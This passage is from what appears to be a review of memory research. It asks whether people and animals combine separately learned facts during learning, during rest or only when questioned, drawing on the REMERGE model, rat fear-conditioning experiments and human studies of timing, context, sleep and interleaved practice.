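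A joined memory might also make people think they had seen A and C together. After Shohamy and Wagner's experiment, students who generalised well seemed to believe they had studied the untrained pairs, but the only evidence for this was informal conversations. When De Araujo Sanchez and Zeithamova asked systematically, most people knew they were making new judgements, and those who generalised more were no more likely to have false memories. This is evidence against a single blended record, but not against the brain keeping both a joined record and separate ones.

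The film study found signs of joining during learning, but people did not link A with C as quickly as expected. They were slower and less accurate at this than at remembering any pair they had seen, with reported effect sizes of 0.11 to 0.21 for accuracy and 0.31 to 0.46 for speed. These findings may be compatible, because the volunteers had watched each real pair five times but had never seen A with C. A link they formed during learning could therefore be weaker and take longer to retrieve.

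A slow answer therefore doesn't prove that someone waited until the test to combine the facts. It is more informative to compare inferences with one another to see whether people answer faster when the old memory came back strongly during learning. Molitor and colleagues found that people were both faster and more accurate in those cases. But a well-learned A–B pair would probably come back more strongly during learning and also be easier to use at the test, so the strong revival may not have caused the faster answers.

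## How are premises joined when the question is asked?

In retrieval-time inference, Monday's and Thursday's remarks stay separate until somebody asks about Russ. The question brings back the name "Hay", which then cues the remark about Showing, just as hearing the name would.

Pattern separation seems to hinder joining premises, because distinct codes hide what experiences have in common. Kumaran and McClelland (2012), in *Generalization Through the Recurrent Interaction of Episodic Memories*, built a small neural network called REMERGE (recurrency and episodic memory results in generalization) to test whether memories with no overlap could still support inference. They found that such memories could, as long as what is retrieved can be fed back in as a cue.

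### How REMERGE works

The network has one layer of units for items and another for remembered pairs. In our example, Russ, Hay and Showing each have an item unit. One pair unit stands for Russ with Hay and another for Hay with Showing, but no unit stands for Russ with Showing. Each pair unit connects in both directions with its two item units, so activity can travel from one item unit through the pair unit to the other.

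Kumaran and McClelland start their network with the pairs already in memory instead of simulating how they are learned, and they give better-learned pairs stronger connections. The connections stay fixed during a test, so the network can't solve the problem by storing a new link.

At each time step, a unit adds up what it receives:

input(t) = sum of (connection weight × activity of sending unit) + 0.5 × external input

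External input goes only to the items in the question. The unit then combines its current input with its input from the step before:

net(t) = 0.2 × input(t) + 0.8 × input(t − 1)

An item unit converts the result into an activity level between 0 and 1:

activity = 1 / (1 + e^(−net/τ))

By this formula, a net input of zero gives 0.5, which means that the network has no evidence about the item either way. Pair units compete with one another, so their formula includes the net input to every pair:

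activity of pair i = e^(net of i/τ) / (C^(1/τ) + sum over all pairs of e^(net/τ))

The temperature τ controls the competition between memories. At a low temperature, the best-matching memory takes almost all the activity, while at a higher one several related memories can be active together. The constant C keeps the layer quiet when the input doesn't resemble anything in memory.

### Three passes from Russ to Showing

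Suppose the network also holds two facts about a different couple, one linking a person to their spouse and one linking that spouse to another city. Somebody mentions Russ. The table shows the activity of the units over three passes, with all weights and C set to 1 and τ to 0.25, the settings Kumaran and McClelland use in their first demonstration. To keep the arithmetic short, the example omits blending with the previous step, which mainly affects how quickly the network settles. In each pass, the items update before the pairs.

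| Unit | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russ | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hay | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Showing | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| The other city | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Memory: Russ with Hay | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Memory: Hay with Showing | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Memory: other spouse with other city | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

In the first pass, Russ activates the memory of Russ with Hay. The memory of Hay with Showing is no more active than the one about the other city. If activity could flow only one way, the process would end here, and Showing would have no advantage.

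In the second pass, the Russ–Hay memory activates Hay, raising its activation from 0.50 to 0.95. The two cities are still equally active, but Hay now activates the memory of Hay with Showing, which becomes more active than the competing memory. This difference affects the cities in the third pass, when Showing is at 0.66 and the other city is at 0.57. A fourth pass would widen the gap to 0.68 against 0.54.

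In an experiment, the possible answers usually appear on the screen with the question. If the network receives A with the options C and Z, the memories A–B, B–C and Y–Z start out equally active, because each contains one of the three items. But A–B and B–C both activate B, which strengthens them in return, so they outcompete Y–Z and the network chooses C.

The network in this example can link Hay to Russ, but it can't represent whether Hay is Russ's spouse or his landlord. It could therefore pick Showing from a list of cities, but it couldn't distinguish a question about a spouse's birthplace from one about a landlord's. For ranked items, Kumaran and McClelland build the direction in by hand, making the memory of A beating B excite the choice of A and inhibit the choice of B.

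The process also takes time, and Singh and Schapiro note that searching memory this way requires more computation as the number of memories grows. The brain can keep activity circulating until an answer emerges, whereas a transformer's forward pass goes through each layer only once.

### Why good memory may not be enough

Repeated passes make inference in REMERGE depend on how strongly the premises are stored. With weak connections, the model can often choose correctly between items presented together but still fail at inference, because the bridge item never becomes active enough to retrieve the second memory. Inference improves as the connections get stronger but lags behind memory for the premises, especially at low temperatures.

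This could explain why some people remember the pairs but rarely connect them. In an experiment by Zeithamova and Preston, 23 people saw each pair of objects only once. The 12 better reasoners got 73 per cent of the inferences right, and the other 11 got 54 per cent, close to guessing. The two groups scored 85 and 77 per cent on the pairs themselves. Zeithamova and Preston suggested that the better group had formed joined memories. Kumaran and McClelland reproduced both groups' scores without joined memories by setting the connection weights to 1.52 for one group and 1.47 for the other.

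The simulation's weights and other settings were chosen to match the results, so it shows only that a small difference in memory could produce a large difference in inference. That possibility makes a gap between two people's scores poor evidence that they used different mechanisms.

### Does the brain have such a loop?

In the traditional picture, information passes through the hippocampus in one direction, entering from the superficial (upper) layers of the entorhinal cortex and leaving through the deep layers. Kumaran and McClelland cite anatomical evidence that the deep layers also connect back to the superficial ones. In animals, electrically stimulating one of the hippocampus's output regions can produce activity that re-enters the hippocampus. Kumaran and McClelland call this circuit "big-loop" recurrence, to distinguish it from the local loops inside CA3 that complete a single memory.

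Koster and colleagues (2018), in *Big-Loop Recurrence within the Hippocampal System Supports Integration of Information across Episodes*, looked for the loop in people. They needed an unusually powerful 7-tesla scanner to distinguish the thin layers of the entorhinal cortex. They scanned 26 young men and women during a task that required connecting separate pairs of photographs, according to a press release from Cell Press, the journal's publisher.

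Information that the volunteers had retrieved from memory reappeared in the superficial layers, where new input normally arrives. People whose deep and superficial layers showed stronger coupling also made better inferences. The brain seems to treat a remembered item much as it would treat one on the screen, as REMERGE requires. But a single memory joining A, B and C would also produce output, which might travel round the same loop. The finding is therefore stronger evidence that the brain has the machinery to make inferences at retrieval than that it hadn't already joined the premises.

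Other evidence suggests that people do bring back the bridge item when they need it. *Complementary Structure-Learning Neural Networks for Relational Reasoning* (Russin, Zolfaghar and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Park and colleagues in which volunteers learned how 16 people ranked in popularity and competence. They spent two days learning the rankings within two separate groups. On the third day, they learned comparisons that linked the groups through a few "hub" faces. They were then asked to compare people across the groups, and got 93.6 per cent right.

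The researchers relied on the brain's tendency to respond less to something it has just processed. Responses in the hippocampus suggested that volunteers had retrieved a relevant hub while comparing two faces, although the hub was neither of them. Areas of the cortex had developed a map-like code for the rankings, but it was weaker for comparisons between groups. Perhaps the volunteers relied on the hub because they had not had time to build a single map.

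In 2016 the creators of REMERGE and a colleague added this kind of recurrent retrieval to the broader theory of fast and slow learning, in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*

### Better episodes, better inferences

If people chain separate memories, they should make better inferences when they remember the individual episodes well. If they merge the episodes into a single record, they might make the inference easily but forget which items they had seen together. Banino, Koster and colleagues (2016) tested these predictions in *Retrieval-Based Model Accounts for Striking Profile of Episodic Memory and Generalization* by adding a question to a standard associative-inference task.

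In their first experiment, 24 people studied pairs from 80 sets of three objects and then chose which of two objects went with a cue object. After each choice, they also said whether the chosen object had appeared with the cue or was connected to it only through another object. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time on both questions.

| Pair | Chose the right object | Knew whether the objects had appeared together |
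|---|---|---|
| A with B | 93% | 83% |
| B with C | 89% | 57% |
| A with C, never shown together | 83% | 69% |

People usually knew that B and C belonged together, but could barely tell that they had seen them as a pair. This looks like the confusion a merged memory would cause. But when people did remember that A and B had been a real pair, or that B and C had, they were more likely to link A with C correctly. Banino and colleagues found the same relationship in a second experiment, where they told people to keep the pairs separate and didn't warn them about the inference test, and again in a third.

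REMERGE can account for both results. Banino and colleagues gave B–C weaker connections because they assumed that learning A–B first had made B–C slightly harder to learn. When the network receives B and C, it also partly recalls A. Since A isn't on the screen, this recall counts as evidence that B and C were not a real pair. So people could forget that they saw B with C even if they had stored the two pairs separately.

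The researchers compared REMERGE with three models that stored A, B and C together. The simplest, which had only the merged memory, fitted the results badly. The best of the three also kept the separate pairs and fitted almost as well as REMERGE, with a misfit score of 252, compared with 250 for REMERGE and 332 for random guessing. REMERGE had a clearer lead on a measure that penalises adjustable settings, of which it has one fewer than that model. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against a merged record that replaces the originals, but much weaker evidence against one that exists alongside them.

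Some sets of objects may also be easier to remember than others. People would then do better on every question about those sets, no matter how they made the inference.

Binte Mohd Ikhsan, Bisby and colleagues (2020), in *EPS mid-career prize 2018*, addressed part of this problem by using longer chains. Volunteers saw only adjacent pairs from each chain and imagined the two things interacting, such as an object with a place (A–B), the place with a famous person (B–C), and the person with an animal (C–D). Their accuracy at linking A with C rose with the product of their accuracy on A–B and B–C, but did not track their accuracy on C–D, which isn't needed for the inference.

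If people chain two premises when asked a question, their chance of recalling both is the product of their chances of recalling each, provided these are independent. Someone with an 80 per cent chance of recalling each premise would have a 64 per cent chance of recalling both. But joining the premises during learning would also depend on both, so the product can't be used to tell when people made the connection.

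A more informative result from the same experiments is that remembering one pair from an open chain made volunteers no more likely to remember another. This would be hard to explain if they had already merged the whole chain into one memory. When they had seen every possible pair from a set of three, by contrast, they tended to remember all of its pairs or none, as if they had stored a single event. Binte Mohd Ikhsan and colleagues reproduced this difference with a simple network that performs pattern completion.

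Test conditions can also affect how well people infer. In *The effects of episodic context on memory integration*, volunteers linked events better when researchers showed them the original background again with the question. They could also connect events that shared only a background. The background must have helped at the test, since it reappeared then. It probably made separate memories easier to find, but it could also have helped people retrieve a link they had already stored.

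### A correct inference can leave a false memory

Recalling two memories together can also cause people to mix up their details. Carpenter and colleagues found that people who had learned about overlapping events sometimes attributed details of one event to the other. Suppose the listener heard about Russ in a café and about Hay in an office. After working out where Russ's spouse was born, they might remember both conversations as happening in the café.

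According to a summary in *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm*, the errors appeared only after people had taken the inference test, and only for the inferences they got right. Seeing events that could be linked did not produce the errors, and false memories that people already had before the test did not predict whether they would make the inference.

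The results suggest that the events were still fairly separate in memory before anyone asked a question, and that people mixed up their details while connecting them. If people had blended the events during learning, the confusion should have been there already. The results are less of a problem for the view that the brain stores a joined record and also keeps the originals, since the question might prompt people to use the joined record.

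Kumaran and McClelland think a link that emerges during retrieval could also become a separate memory, though their model doesn't simulate this. The listener might then recall Showing directly the next time somebody asks about Russ. An experiment that repeats its inference questions could therefore start by measuring inference at retrieval and end by measuring memory for earlier answers.

### Why brain scans struggle to tell the difference

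Zeithamova and Preston also found that the hippocampus was more active while people studied B–C if they later linked A with C. They saw no such difference while people studied A–B. The obvious interpretation is that people's brains were joining the two pairs as they studied B–C.

Kumaran and McClelland simulated the same study trials without joining the premises. Slightly stronger connections made B–C trials reactivate A–B more strongly, raised the total activity of the pair units, and made the later inference succeed. The difference in activity was much smaller on A–B trials, because there was no earlier related pair to reactivate. So hippocampal activity during learning could predict inference simply because both depend on good memory for the premises.

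REMERGE was less successful with Shohamy and Wagner's acquired-equivalence study. It reproduced the rise in hippocampal activity among students who generalised well, but it also produced a smaller rise for those who generalised poorly, who showed none in the study.

Comparing patterns of brain activity doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose researchers show A and C separately and find that the brain's responses to them have become more alike. The brain may have given them a shared code, or the sight of A may have revived B and then C, while the sight of C revived B and then A. A scanner that tracks changes in blood flow over several seconds would blend these steps, so, as Singh and Schapiro warn, spreading activation can look much like an integrated memory.

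The location of the activity may not do much to distinguish REMERGE from other explanations. Kumaran and McClelland place the separate pair memories mainly in the dentate gyrus and CA3, and the item codes in CA1 and the cortex that feeds the hippocampus. Reviving an item should therefore produce activity in CA1, so REMERGE might also produce the overlap between A and C that Molitor and colleagues found there.

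### Catching the joining as it happens

Measuring response times is the simplest alternative to scanning. In Banino and colleagues' first experiment, people took 2.8 seconds to choose for A–B, 3.6 for B–C and 4.7 for A–C. We would expect the extra second or more for A–C if people had to retrieve one memory and then another. But people were also slower for B–C than for A–B, though neither choice required an inference, so a weak joined memory could also explain the A–C delay, as in the film study. The A–C question also came before the other two questions about the same objects, which may have slowed responses to it further.

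Recordings that follow brain activity over fractions of a second could show the order in which B and C are recalled. Singh and Schapiro recommend measuring electrical or magnetic activity from outside the head, or recording from electrodes inside the brain. If people are chaining, signs of B should appear soon after A, then signs of C. A joined memory could bring back B and C together, or C alone. Its shared code should also produce overlap as soon as A appears, whereas chaining should produce a briefer overlap that builds up.

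Recordings from people with epilepsy provide a hint of slow, looping retrieval. Some cells in and around the hippocampus respond both to pictures of a particular celebrity and to pictures of people associated with that celebrity, typically 300 to 600 milliseconds after the picture appears. Kumaran and McClelland suggest that this delay might leave time for related memories to activate one another, though the recordings did not come from an inference task.

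Another approach is to add a contradictory premise after people have learned the others. Suppose someone learns that A beats B, B beats C and so on down to F, and then learns that F beats A, which turns the list into a circle. REMERGE predicts that people will no longer prefer B to E, because in this model the answer comes from searching the memories as they now stand. Theories in which learning has already given each item a place or value in the list predict that people will go on choosing B. Small studies of chimpanzees and rats suggest that a contradictory pair disrupts their choices, but Kumaran and McClelland call this evidence preliminary.

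Interventions could provide the strongest evidence, if researchers choose the target carefully. Switching off the whole hippocampus during the test would leave the same doubt as the magnetic pulses did, because the brain might need it to read out a memory that was already joined. In one mouse experiment that Singh and Schapiro describe, blocking CA1 during retrieval abolished a learned fear, although the task required no inference. A better test would interrupt only the path that carries retrieved information back into the hippocampus, and only after learning had finished. If animals could still remember A–B and B–C but could no longer infer A–C, they must have been joining the two during the test. Kumaran and McClelland say researchers need to map the circuit more precisely before they can judge whether such an experiment is feasible.

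## What decides whether joining happens at learning, between sessions or at test?

Rats seem able to join premises either during learning or at the test, depending on how often they have experienced the first premise. In a 2025 sensory preconditioning study, Wong and colleagues paired a sound with a light in stage 1, paired the light with a shock in stage 2, and then tested the rats with the sound alone. Rats given 8 sound–light pairings seemed to join the two memories during stage 2, while rats given 32 seemed to join them only at the test.

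### Eight pairings or thirty-two

The experiments depend on the brain storing the two premises in different places. The perirhinal cortex, which lies next to the hippocampus, stores the memory that the sound goes with the light. The basolateral amygdala, which is important for fear, stores the memory that the light goes with the shock. Rats can learn to fear the light without a working perirhinal cortex.

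Disrupting the perirhinal cortex only during stage 2 should therefore leave both premises intact, so a rat that chains them at the test should still fear the sound. A rat that joins them in stage 2 should not, because it has to remember the sound while learning about the shock, and the disruption should prevent that.

Wong, Westbrook and Holmes (2019), in *'Online' integration of sensory and fear memories*, first tried this with 8 pairings. They silenced the perirhinal cortex with a local anaesthetic just before or just after the light–shock pairings. The rats still feared the light, but they froze no more to the sound than when nothing was playing. A drug that stops cells from making new proteins also reduced fear of the sound when given after stage 2, though that experiment had only six rats per group.

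In 2025 the researchers compared 8 pairings with 32. Before stage 2, they gave some rats a drug that blocks NMDA receptors in the perirhinal cortex. Brain cells need these receptors to form many kinds of new association. The drug made rats much less afraid of the sound after 8 pairings but had no reliable effect after 32.

More training had not weakened the inference. In a separate experiment with 30 rats, the sound frightened them more after 32 pairings with the light than after 8, even allowing for the fear shown by rats that had experienced the sound and light separately.

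To find out when the two regions have to communicate, the researchers also disconnected them. Connections between these regions run mainly within each side of the brain (Leir and Gardner, 2025, *Integrating past experiences*). The researchers destroyed the perirhinal cortex on one side and temporarily silenced the amygdala on the other, so neither side had both regions working. In the comparison group, they did both on the same side, which disabled the same amount of tissue but left the connection on the other side intact.

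| Disruption | Pairings | Rats (comparison, disrupted) | Fear of the sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMDA receptors blocked in stage 2 | 8 | 9, 9 | Reduced: F(1,16) = 18.65, p = 0.001 |
| NMDA receptors blocked in stage 2 | 32 | 9, 10 | No reliable change: F(1,17) = 1.27, p = 0.28 |
| Regions disconnected in stage 2 | 8 | 10, 12 | Reduced: F(1,20) = 12.88, p = 0.002 |
| Regions disconnected in stage 2 | 32 | 10, 10 | No reliable change: F(1,18) = 0.09, p = 0.77 |
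| Regions disconnected at the test | 8 | 12, 12 | No reliable change: F(1,22) = 0.19, p = 0.67 |
| Regions disconnected at the test | 32 | 8, 12 | Reduced: F(1,18) = 7.96, p = 0.01 |

None of these treatments reliably changed fear of the light. The disconnection results are especially useful because when the connection mattered depended on the number of pairings. After 8 pairings, it mattered in stage 2 but not at the test, and after 32 the reverse was true. If the procedure simply made rats worse at remembering the sound, its effect should not have changed with training in this way.

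However, each row of the table is a separate experiment, and the researchers did not directly test whether a treatment's effect differed between 8 and 32 pairings. A significant result in one experiment and a non-significant result in another do not establish a difference. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that the effects did differ. Even if the non-significant effects ran in the direction least favourable to this conclusion, the standardised effects after 8 and 32 pairings differ by about two standard errors in each stage 2 comparison and by 1.7 at the test. All three differences are in the predicted direction, which would be unlikely by chance.

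It is less clear that the number of pairings caused the switch, because the rats with 8 pairings had them all in one day, while the rats with 32 had them over four days. The 32-pairing rats therefore also had more sessions and more nights of sleep before stage 2, and their first memory of the sound and light was older.

In 2019, Wong and colleagues raised another possible explanation for the results after 8 pairings. The perirhinal cortex might make its own copy of the light–shock memory in stage 2, then use that copy to chain the premises at the test. It might need information from the amygdala to make the copy but not to use it. That would produce the same results as joining in stage 2.

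### Why would more training delay the joining?

Wong and colleagues think longer training teaches rats the order of events. After a few pairings, the sound and the light each remind the rat of the other. The light therefore reminds the rat of the sound in stage 2, and the rat can link the sound with the shock. After many pairings, the rat has learned that the light follows the sound and that nothing follows the light. The light no longer reminds it of the sound, so it can't make that link in stage 2. It can make the link at the test, when the sound strongly reminds it of the light and the light reminds it of the shock.

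The researchers rejected a simpler explanation, that familiar stimuli become worse at bringing each other to mind, because chaining still requires the sound to bring the light to mind.

Reversing stage 1, so that the light comes before the sound, could test their explanation. If they are right, the light should keep bringing back the memory of the sound however many pairings the rat has had, and blocking the NMDA receptors in stage 2 should reduce fear of the sound even after extensive training. The 2025 paper proposes this experiment but doesn't report it, and Leir and Gardner consider the reason for the switch unsettled.

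Extra training in stage 2 might also delay joining. Wong and colleagues describe an experiment with food rewards in which animals needed many stage 2 trials to learn which cue led to food. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex just before the test disrupted the inference, which suggests the animals joined the premises at test. But the experiment also differed from the fear experiments in its use of reward and its procedure, so the number of trials may not explain the delay.

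If order is what matters, the rat results may not apply to most of the human experiments. Those experiments usually show A and B side by side, so practice doesn't teach people that one comes first. This may be why thorough practice on A–B seemed to promote joining during learning in the front of the hippocampus in Schlichting's study, but seemed to prevent joining during learning in rats. Sentences do have an order, so a listener who has often heard "Russ is married to Hay" may think of Hay on hearing "Russ" but not the reverse. On Thursday, "Hay" might then not remind the listener of Russ, and the listener would have to connect the facts when somebody asked about Russ.

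### Time between the premises

People are slightly better at connecting facts they learned on the same day. In *Temporal Proximity Promotes Integration of Overlapping Events* (Zeithamova and Preston, 2017), 29 people learned pairs, each made up of an object and a face or house. They learned half the pairs a day before a brain scan and the other half 30 to 60 minutes before. In the scanner, they saw each object once with a new object, and nobody told them to look for connections. They then took a surprise test on which face or house went with each new object.

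People remembered 92 per cent of the same-day pairs and 87 per cent of the older ones, so forgetting could explain some of the difference in inference. But on questions for which they remembered the first pair, people still scored higher for same-day pairs (65 per cent) than for older ones (60 per cent), where guessing would give 50 per cent. Memory for the second pairs was the same in both conditions.

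The scans suggest that joining requires more than remembering the first premise while learning the second. Signs of the old face or house were about equally strong whether people had learned it that day or the day before. The researchers also used a program that Richter and colleagues had trained on other people's brain activity to distinguish joining two memories from only retrieving the old one or storing the new one. Its output showed more evidence of joining when the first pair had been learned that day, and more evidence of storing the new pair separately when the first had been learned the day before.

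These differences are small, and the published p-values appear to come from one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would give p-values of about 0.04 for the difference in accuracy among remembered pairs and 0.05 for the difference in joining.

Brain activity during the inference test also differed between the conditions. A second program used this activity to classify questions as involving a same-day or an older pair, and was correct 53.4 per cent of the time, reliably better than chance. Zeithamova and Preston think people were retrieving joined memories for the same-day pairs and combining separate memories for the older ones. But the program may have detected only how old the memories were, and people whose brain activity differed more between the conditions were no better at inference.

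Experiments with mice suggest a possible reason closeness in time helps. According to the review *The brain in motion*, mice that visited two places within five hours of each other used many of the same hippocampal cells to represent both. When they later received a shock in one place, they also became afraid of the other. Mice that made the visits seven days apart did not use the same cells, and Zeithamova and Preston note that their fear did not spread. One theory is that recently active cells are easier to recruit for a new memory.

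In the mouse experiment, the two memories had no obvious bridge item. Closeness in time may therefore link unrelated memories as well as help join facts that together support a conclusion. For example, someone who hears about Hay and about the weather on the same afternoon could link the two in memory, even though no useful conclusion follows from combining them.

### A shared setting

Seeing the original background again can help people connect events, but learning two related facts against the same background doesn't seem to make people join them during learning. *The effects of episodic context on memory integration* compared these two effects in online experiments with 56 and 54 participants. People learned to connect a face with a bird through a word that had been paired with each. The two pairs appeared over either the same background photograph or different ones.

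In the first experiment, the test showed no background. Whether the pairs had shared a background made no reliable difference to accuracy, speed or confidence, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no difference. In the second experiment, the background reappeared with the question, and people were about 12 percentage points more accurate if both pairs had shared it. When a face and a bird had only the background in common, people scored about 9 percentage points above chance, whereas those in the first experiment had scored at chance.

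If a shared background had caused people to join the pairs during learning, it should have improved their performance in the first experiment too. The results therefore suggest that the background helped them find separate memories at the test. But the comparison between the experiments is limited evidence for this, because the benefit of a shared background differed reliably between them for speed but not for accuracy (p = 0.14).

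The researchers cite an earlier study by Cox and colleagues that did find signs of joining when events shared a setting. Earlier experiments on context typically gave each event its own background, whereas in the newer ones several consecutive events shared one. A background that appears with many events may be too common to bring any particular one to mind. Sharing a background also made the original pairs slightly harder to remember, a drawback of learning similar things in the same place.

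### Mixed or separate practice

Teachers and experimenters can present premises in blocks, with all the A–B pairs before any B–C pairs, or interleave them by mixing the two. Either order could help people join premises during learning. Schlichting and colleagues point out that blocked practice makes the first memory stronger by the time the second premise arrives, while interleaving makes it more recent. Both strong and recent memories are easier to bring back.

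Zhou, Tandoc and colleagues (2020), in *Interleaving facilitates the rapid formation of distributed representations*, found that the best order depends on how people learn the pairs. In their first two experiments, people saw two objects together and made up a story about them. In both experiments, they later got 85 per cent of inferences right for interleaved pairs, compared with 79 per cent (first experiment) and 81 per cent (second) for blocked pairs. Neither difference was reliable.

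Interleaving did have an effect when people had to judge quickly whether two objects had appeared as a pair. They were slower to reject A with C after interleaved practice than after blocked practice. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that interleaving had created a direct link between A and C. After blocked practice, people with enough time could answer inference questions just as well by connecting separate memories.

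In a third experiment, people saw objects one at a time in a continuous stream and judged whether each looked heavier than the one before. Nobody told them that the stream contained pairs, so they could learn the pairs only from which objects usually came next to each other. They later got 61 per cent of inferences right for interleaved pairs. For blocked pairs they got 47 per cent, which was no better than guessing.

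Zhou and colleagues argue that chaining works badly here because the stream contains many accidental neighbours. A memory system that records every pair of neighbours separately would retrieve accidental connections along with real ones. Gradual learning from mixed examples can give more weight to the connections that recur. However, the analysis of the third experiment excluded 61 of the 104 participants, mostly because of poor memory for the pairs or missed responses, so the size of the effect may be different in people in general.

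When people learn a ranking, mixing all the material from the start can make inference harder. Berens and Bird (2022, *Hippocampal and medial prefrontal cortices encode structural task representations*) taught 34 people the order of seven wall textures by showing them neighbouring pairs. One group practised all six pairs in random order from the start. The other began with one pair and gradually added the rest, while still practising the earlier ones. Both groups remembered the pairs about equally well, but the second group was much better at inferring the order of textures they had never seen together.

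The benefit probably comes from building up the list in order. The second group's practice wasn't blocked in Zhou's sense, because old pairs kept appearing among the new ones. Both groups also tended to be more accurate when two textures were further apart in the list. If people were chaining pairs, longer distances should have been harder, since they require more steps. This suggests that both groups had learned something about each texture's place in the list before the test.

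### What the learner already knows

People who know something about a subject usually learn more about it more easily. They may also connect new facts more easily, because the new facts bring relevant knowledge to mind. *Integrating educational knowledge* found that reactivating prior knowledge during learning helped people connect it with new material.

Zhang, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *Neural substrates of knowledge integration*, contrast this with learning arbitrary pairs. In their summary of earlier research, the brain typically takes days to reorganise memories of arbitrary pairs, but it can fit meaningful information into existing knowledge much faster. Learning meaningful information also involves more of the cortex, and the memory depends on the hippocampus for less time.

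Zhang and colleagues tried to improve this process by applying weak electrical stimulation to either the angular gyrus, towards the back of the brain, or part of the prefrontal cortex before people read pairs of related facts. In experiments with 53 and 51 people, neither kind of stimulation raised the average number of conclusions people could draw. Activity in these regions may still matter, since stimulation doesn't necessarily make a region work better.

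People can also use prior knowledge to learn something new without joining the two in memory. In *Prior knowledge scaffolds acquisition of new memories but only sleep supports integration*, people first learned the structure of a category and then learned new examples in the same session. They used the structure to learn the examples, but their memories of the examples remained strongly tied to the phase of the experiment in which they had learned them. The researchers concluded that integrating the examples with the structure required sleep.

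These findings may be compatible. A well-known fact about Hay could make it easier to learn where Hay was born, and even bring Russ to mind, without causing the listener to store Russ and Showing together. With real facts, the effect of knowing the subject is also hard to separate from the effect of guessing well. Bauer's students, for example, answered some questions after learning only one fact.

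### Sleep and rest

Sleep can join two premises only when it comes after both have been learned. In Zeithamova and Preston's experiment, the night came between the premises, so people had only the first one to consolidate.

Ellenbogen and colleagues reported in 2007 that people became better at transitive inference in the hours after learning all the pairs. People tested within minutes remembered the pairs but could not infer the order of untrained ones, while people tested 12 or 24 hours later could. Among those tested after 12 hours, people who had slept did better than people who had stayed awake, but only on the pair whose items were furthest apart in the order. Those who had stayed awake also improved, so time may help even without sleep.

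Later findings are mixed. Tompary and Davachi (2024), in *Integration of overlapping sequences emerges with consolidation*, cite several studies in which a delay improved transitive inference. But Berens and Bird found no detectable effect on accuracy. Their volunteers learned one list the day before the test and another shortly before it. They answered questions about the older list faster, including questions about pairs they had practised, so the extra speed isn't specific to inference.

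Two features of this experiment could have hidden a benefit from a night's delay. The group that learned the pairs gradually was nearly perfect on the older list, so it had little room to improve. Everyone also learned the older list first, so practice at the task could have helped them with the newer one. But the group that practised in random order had plenty of room to improve, and the delay did not reliably help it either.

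Replay is one way the brain might join premises during a delay. During rest and sleep, groups of hippocampal cells become active again in patterns that resemble those from earlier experiences. Berens and Bird suggest that sleep might help because the brain can replay events out of order. If it replays Monday's conversation next to Thursday's, it could link Russ with Showing before anybody asks.

Barron and colleagues (2020) found direct links of this kind in the hippocampus of resting mice. In both mice and people, hippocampal activity during the inference test also seemed to move forward through the learned associations. So the brain may link premises during rest and still go through them again at the test. The recordings from resting mice don't show that the animals needed this activity to make the inference.

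Tompary and Davachi looked for the effects of consolidation in reaction times. Volunteers saw many sequences of three objects. Each sequence began with the same two objects and ended with one of two others, so the two possible endings never appeared together. They learned one set of sequences the day before the test and another on the day of the test. At the test, they saw single objects and said whether each was old or new.

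In both experiments, seeing one ending made people faster to recognise the other if they had learned the sequences the day before (p = 0.005 and p = 0.02), but made no reliable difference if they had learned them the same day. Neither experiment found a reliable difference between the next-day and same-day effects (p = 0.11 and p = 0.26). Because both experiments showed the same pattern, it is plausible that the two endings became linked overnight, but the experiments do not establish this.

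The delay also made no difference when the researchers asked people directly which endings belonged together. In the second experiment, people got 63 per cent right for the older sequences and 64 per cent for the newer ones. Perhaps sleep creates automatic links that help people react quickly, while people with time to think can connect separate memories without those links. This would resemble the difference between Zhou's fast and slow tests.

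The brain scan results were also mixed. After a day, the medial prefrontal cortex represented the two endings less similarly on average, the opposite of what Tompary and Davachi expected. But among the 24 participants, those whose representations became more similar tended to have a larger reaction-time effect for the older sequences (a correlation of 0.57). In their 2017 study, they did find more overlap after a week, but they didn't test whether people had become better at connecting the memories. No single experiment in this series has shown both that a delay increases overlap in the brain's representations on average and that people make better inferences as a result.

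### Which conditions favour which mechanism?

The conditions below change the balance between mechanisms, and more than one can apply at once.

| Condition | Mechanism it seems to favour | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| A few exposures to the first premise | Joining during learning | Chaining within the perirhinal cortex could explain the rat results |
| Many exposures to the first premise, always in the same order | Chaining at the test | The rats' extra exposures were also spread over more days |
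| Both premises learned on the same day | Joining during learning | The advantage over premises learned a day apart was only five percentage points |
| Premises learned a day apart | Separate storage, then combining at the test | The old memory still came back during learning |
| Original setting present with the question | Combining at the test | The benefit differed reliably between experiments for speed, not accuracy |
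| Pairs taught directly, in blocks | Combining at the test, though joining during learning is also possible | Brain scans after blocked practice show signs of joining in some regions |
| Pairs picked up from an interleaved stream | Gradual joining during learning | The analysis excluded more than half of the participants |
| Ranked pairs added gradually, in order | Learning each item's place in the list before the test | People also seemed to learn places in the list after random practice |
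| Relevant prior knowledge active during learning | Joining during learning | Prior knowledge can help people learn facts without joining them |
| Rest or sleep after both premises | Joining between sessions | Experiments disagree, and the key ones found no reliable interaction with delay |

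## Can people draw such inferences without working through the steps?

Most people know that a windmill is larger than a toaster, though they have probably never compared the two. They have to think harder to work out whether Leo is taller than Zoe after being told that Max is shorter than Leo, Zoe is shorter than Owen, and Owen is shorter than Max. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses these examples to distinguish two ways of answering a question about rank. In geometric inference, the person has already learned where each item belongs on an internal scale and compares the two positions. In algebraic inference, the person steps through the premises, from Leo to Max to Owen to Zoe.

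Geometric inference depends on work done before the test. Algebraic inference resembles chaining, except that the premises may be on a page or screen instead of in memory.

### Opposite effects of distance

The two methods make different questions hard. The number of premises separating two items is their symbolic distance, so Leo and Zoe are at distance 3. Suppose an internal scale places neighbouring items one unit apart, but each item's position is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 1, whenever someone consults it. The error in the difference between two positions then has a standard deviation of √2, and the chance of a correct answer at distance d is:

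accuracy = Φ(d/√2)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Accuracy rises with distance because items farther apart are harder to confuse.

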